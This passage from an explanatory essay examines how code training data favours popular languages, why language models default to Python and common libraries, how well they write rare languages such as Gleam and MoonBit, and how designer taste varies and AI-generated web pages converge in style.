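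Hugging Face warns that widely used languages such as C, JavaScript and Python are heavily overrepresented compared with niche ones, and that most of the human language in the code is English. "Overrepresented" means that these languages supply far more code, not necessarily that their coverage ratios are above 1. Calculating a ratio for Python would require knowing how much of the world's programming is done in it, and a lot of that happens inside companies. *CIDR* (2026) notes that earlier code datasets draw only on public repositories, so a language used only inside one bank would have no coverage.

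The corpus also shows which libraries people use. The dataset's page lists ten sample repositories, including a calculator, a practice navigation bar and two personal portfolios. One uses Material UI and another Tailwind CSS, both popular kits for styling web pages. Ten repositories are far too few to estimate how common each library or type of project is, but they show how a model can learn design habits from beginners' exercises as well as from professional software.

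Some developers keep only popular code. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a corpus built by crawling GitHub and keeping repositories with at least 10 stars, which are bookmarks from other users. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) reports that R, a language for statistics, had 981,000 public repositories in July 2025, but only about 18,000 had more than 10 stars. For Lua, which is common in games, the figures were 517,000 and 19,000. These counts suggest that a 10-star minimum would remove about 98% of R repositories and 96% of Lua ones, leaving slightly fewer for R than for Lua. Perhaps statisticians often publish analyses that matter to only one project, so strangers have little reason to star them.

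Developers may then give Python extra weight. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) starts from each language's natural share of the data, then raises Python's share and lowers those of Dart, Scala and Lua. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) uses 26.7 billion tokens about changes to popular projects in general and 41.9 billion about changes to Python projects. It includes the Python set "to ensure alignment with benchmarks". As with the web text for *Olmo 3*, code gets more weight if it helps with existing tests. In *CodeMidas* (2026), a collection of 5,545 tasks for reinforcement learning, 5 of the 23 languages account for 80% of tasks, with Python first at 21.4%.

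### Which languages and libraries models choose

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models programming tasks that didn't name a language. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. On six sets of standard problems, the eight models used Python for 90–97% of the tasks.

Python is a sensible choice for a short exercise, so the researchers also described five projects for which they considered it a poor fit, mainly because it runs slowly. They asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 model-project combinations (58%). Seven of the eight models used it most often even for a trading platform that had to respond with very little delay. No model ever used Rust, a language known for speed and memory safety.

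Another experiment tested library choice on 525 Python tasks that came with reference solutions. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. This shows a strong habit of using NumPy, but a solution that differs from the reference isn't necessarily worse. Twist and colleagues found it surprising that each model used only 32 to 39 libraries, but the reference solutions used only 34.

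Tasks that several libraries can handle provide better evidence of a narrow default. The researchers looked for alternatives that were gaining GitHub stars faster than the models' usual choice.

| Job | Usual choice | Faster-growing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Working with tables of data | pandas (from 2010), 58% of tasks | Polars (2020), never |
| Building a web server | Flask (2010), 88% of answers | FastAPI (2018), 9% |
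| Spreading work across computers | Dask (2015), 52% of answers | Ray (2016), 16% |

Stars measure attention rather than quality, so these figures don't prove that the alternatives were better. The default also varied between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose FastAPI more often than Flask, by 48% to 39%.

The researchers then asked the models to rank the best languages for the same five projects. The top recommendation matched the model's most-used language in only 7 of the 40 combinations. The models usually wrote in Python, even though they did not rank it highly and sometimes left it out of their rankings. They had evidently learned that other languages suited the work, much as models in the Community Alignment study could express traditional values that rarely appeared in their default replies. More Rust in the training data might therefore change little unless training also taught the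 models to use the languages they recommend.

### Whether abundance explains the preference for Python

Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of Python in training data fully explains why models prefer it. Python has not historically been the most used language, and it had the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024. An even sample of GitHub should therefore produce a more balanced mix than 90–97% Python. They suggest that model developers favour Python when they build the corpus, or encourage it in post-training.

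Some of the newer training recipes favour Python, which makes this more plausible. But those recipes were used for other models, and the developers of the eight tested models mostly haven't disclosed their training data.

Abundance could also have a larger effect than the raw shares suggest, because training and sampling can exaggerate the lead of the most common language. If 40% of the code in a corpus were Python and three other languages had 20% each, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would raise Python's share to 57%. Sampling can't be the full explanation, since the commercial models ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves the shares unchanged, but reward training can have a similar effect.

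Python's overall share may also be the wrong figure to compare. When someone describes a small problem in plain English, the most relevant training examples are tutorials, exercises and answers to beginners' questions. Python could easily be more common among these than on GitHub as a whole. To test this, researchers would need a model with a public training corpus, where they could count how often each language follows such descriptions.

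### Writing in a rare language

A user who wants Rust can ask for it, but naming a language helps only if the model can write it. Giagnorio and colleagues tested four models in nine languages. Two of these, Gleam and MoonBit, are so new that the models' training data contained almost no code in them. The researchers translated the same problems into every language and ran each model ten times on each problem. The table shows how often two of the models passed all the tests on the first attempt on the hardest set of 227 problems.

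| Language | Public repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Model performance drops sharply when a programming language has less than a certain amount of public code, but above that point the amount matters less than one might expect. The reasoning model o3-mini did almost as well in Haskell as in Java, which has 120 times as many repositories.

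Similarity to a common language seems to help models write code in a less common one. In 11 of 12 comparisons, models did better in Lua than in R, although R has nearly twice as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that this is because Lua is more like Python. Judging by the star counts, a corpus of popular repositories would contain about as many in Lua as in R, which might also explain the result.

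A clearer example is an easy MoonBit problem that asks for the volume of a cube. The prompt supplies the function's first line, which looks much like Rust, and the model only has to return the side length multiplied by itself twice. The line that does this is the same in Java, Rust and MoonBit, so a model can get it right without knowing any MoonBit. On the two easier sets of problems, models passed up to 20% of the time in the new languages.

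On harder problems in the lesser-known languages, the models failed mainly because they hadn't learned the grammar. Syntax errors, which break a language's rules, made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit and 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In the better-known languages other than Java, they typically made up less than 10% of failures, and the rest were programs that crashed or gave a wrong result.

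The training data for both models in the table ended in October 2023, and even by March 2024 GitHub had only 560 repositories in Gleam and 7 in MoonBit. Newer models have probably seen more of both languages and may do much better. But the results still apply to companies with private languages, because models can't learn those languages from public code.

### Teaching a model the missing language

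The simplest remedies add information to the prompt. Five examples of similar code worked slightly better than extracts from the language's documentation, possibly because examples show the grammar directly. On the hardest problems, five examples raised o3-mini's pass rate in MoonBit from 1% to 12%, but raised GPT-4o's pass rate in Gleam only from 0.97% to 1.23%.

For the hardest problems, training Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on the language worked better.

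| Training on the new language | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Descriptions paired with code | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pretraining on all available code and documentation | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pretraining, then restoring the ability to follow instructions | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Further pretraining could use far more data, because few programmers write a description for every function. For Gleam, it used 28.3 million tokens, compared with 3.6 million for the paired examples. But further pretraining can damage a finished model's ability to follow instructions. The researchers therefore trained the base model, which has had no post-training, and then calculated

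new model = base model trained on Gleam + (finished model − original base model)

Each term is a complete list of the model's parameters, and a program adds and subtracts these lists parameter by parameter. The part in brackets is what post-training changed, so adding it restores most of the ability to follow instructions without repeating the post-training.

The 28.3 million tokens of Gleam are less than a hundred-thousandth of the training version of *The Stack v3*. A group with little text might therefore gain a lot from a stage of training devoted to it, even if its share of the main corpus stays tiny. However, a programming language has strict rules, a manual and closely related languages, which make it easier to learn from a few examples than unwritten customs, such as how a community consoles a widow.

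Code can also pass the tests without being what a Gleam programmer would have written. The researchers asked Gleam's creators to check 50 of the translated problems, and the creators found no major errors but suggested a number of style changes.

### Twenty designers and 600 pairs of screens

Style matters even more in visual design, where experts often disagree. For *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produce 400 phone screen designs. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, compared the same 600 pairs, making 12,000 comparisons. For each pair, they said which screen was better and whether it was much better.

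Two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time on average. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with what chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement was 37.6%, and chance would produce about 50%, so alpha was 1 − 0.376/0.5, or about 0.25, far below the usual minimum of 0.67. Clear majorities are still possible with an alpha this low, because designers would agree about this often if they split roughly 15 to 5 on every pair.

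Agreement was highest for form screens, at 72%, and lowest for camera, login, media player and terms-of-service screens, at 54–57%. Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs on which the group had split almost evenly. Some liked sparse screens, while others wanted more options in view. They also disagreed about dark backgrounds, large decorative images, and whether a single button should dominate. A majority vote would hide these ordinary differences in taste.

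Peng and colleagues then adapted a small model that scores screenshots. They trained personal models, each on 360 comparisons by a single designer, and a pooled model on all 7,200 training comparisons by the whole group. On new pairs, the personal models predicted their designer's choice 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the pooled model, or about three more correct predictions per designer out of 120. This advantage is small, though impressive given that each personal model had a twentieth of the data. It also depended on training data about how strongly each designer preferred one screen to the other, since personal models trained only on which screen the designer chose scored 57.2%.

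Neither kind of model predicted designers' choices well. Based on the agreement figures, a program that always predicted the majority's choice would match between 64% and 77% of individual choices. The pooled model therefore hadn't learned even the average taste well, and a better pooled model might beat these personal ones. Some choices may also be impossible to predict because designers are inconsistent. Peng and colleagues noticed some designers changing their minds while deciding, but did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice.

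### How similar generated pages are

People whose tastes differ this much might still get similar pages from every tool. To measure this similarity, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Design Theater*, gave 24 design tasks to ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt. They compared the 120 resulting pages using three distances, where lower means more similar: a model's comparison of the overall appearance of screenshots, a comparison of colours, and the number of changes needed to turn one page's layout into another's.

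| | Most similar pair of tools | Least similar pair of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Claude and v0, 0.119 | ChatGPT and Firebase, 0.151 |
| Layout | Bolt and Claude, 0.181 | Claude and ChatGPT, 0.211 |
| Colour | Claude and v0, 20.6 | Bolt and ChatGPT, 39.7 |

Imteyaz and colleagues conclude that the tools converge in appearance and layout but vary more in colour. The table supports this only weakly. A narrow range of distances shows that every pair of tools was about equally far apart, which could also be true of five tools with very different styles. The average distance in appearance was 0.137, but judging whether that is small would require measuring pages that human designers made for the same tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no such comparison. They also told every tool to use plain web code without outside libraries, which may have made the pages more alike.

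Web pages were becoming more similar long before these tools existed. Goree and colleagues (2021), cited by Imteyaz and colleagues, found that the distance between layouts fell by more than 30% after 2007, largely because sites adopted shared kits such as Bootstrap. A model that learned from those sites could make similar pages just by imitating them accurately.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, argue that generated pages could make this worse. "Vibe coding" means describing software to a model and letting it write the code. Shin and colleagues reviewed 63 papers, blog posts and discussions and tried six tools, but did not measure how similar the generated pages were. In their view, people without design training tend to accept the first plausible page because it is hard to change code they don't understand and they may doubt their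 own judgment.

Shin and colleagues give an example in which models made a sparse page for a Japanese retail chain and described the sparseness as a Japanese preference. They cite research finding that Japanese web design favours dense information. The example shows that models can override a regional taste with a default style and present the result as that taste, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Some Japanese shop owners will also want a sparse page.

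Shin and colleagues propose "productive friction", making the user stop and choose before the model writes any code. Someone who wants a page for a café in São Paulo might first see several sets of images, some with bright patterns and others based on the city's architecture. This idea has some support from a small study in which people who sketched their websites first kept fewer of ChatGPT's defaults. But the options offered could themselves be stereotypes, and a café owner in a hurry may just want a page with the opening hours.

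### Fonts and colours in the instructions

Developers can also change the default look without retraining a model. *Generative UI*, by Google researchers Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), describes a system that answers questions with custom web pages. The system's instructions to the model contain a short section on style. When the researchers replaced this section with more detailed versions that specified colours and fonts, called "Classic" and "Wizard Green", the pages followed the new style, and even the generated pictures and icons matched it.

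In this system, the model could produce several looks, and a few lines of text selected one. The developers could let users write those lines. That would be much easier than collecting thousands of examples of each visual taste, at least for tastes people can put into words.

Leviathan and colleagues also asked people to compare the system's pages with other formats. Raters preferred the generated page to a formatted chatbot answer 82.8% of the time. When the alternative was a page by a human web developer, they preferred the human page 50% of the time and the generated page 35.3%, and were otherwise neutral. Only two people rated each result, so the study can't show whether the generated pages suited minority tastes. The human pages are also an imperfect benchmark for originality, because Google encouraged the developers to use AI tools.

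### When common defaults help

There are good reasons for a model to choose what most people use. Twist and colleagues point out that well-known libraries tend to be actively maintained, so code that uses them is more likely to run. Other people can also read it, so if a charity's only programmer leaves, the next one will probably find a Flask website easier to take over than one built on an unfamiliar library.

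Familiar designs save effort too. A visitor who has used many online forms knows where to look for the button on the next one, and forms were the screens on which the designers agreed most. Shared components can also help disabled people. Once the maintainers of a popular menu make it work with a keyboard and a screen reader, every site that uses it can benefit.

However, a page can have the familiar look without these benefits. Each task in *Design Theater* implied certain design principles. On the tasks about how a page behaves, such as showing users what is happening and helping them recover from mistakes, ChatGPT implemented 38% of the principles and the other four tools implemented at most 6%. The ban on outside libraries may have made this harder. The finished pages also lacked about a quarter of what was in the tools' descriptions of their designs. Someone who can't read code will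 notice an ugly colour but may never discover that the menu doesn't work with a keyboard.

A common default is most justified when the choice affects other people. A programmer who picks an obscure library makes work for colleagues, whereas a dark background on a personal page causes no trouble as long as the text is readable. A default is a bad choice when the task has unusual requirements, as with the trading platform, and it can mislead people who don't know they had a choice. A model could tell them in one sentence that it used Flask and that FastAPI would also work.

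Defaults could become harder to escape if models keep learning from code that earlier models wrote. Twist and colleagues warn of this cycle, but they also cite early evidence that coding agents use a wider range of libraries when they work in real repositories. An existing project shows the agent which tools its owners prefer, so the owners don't have to describe their tastes.
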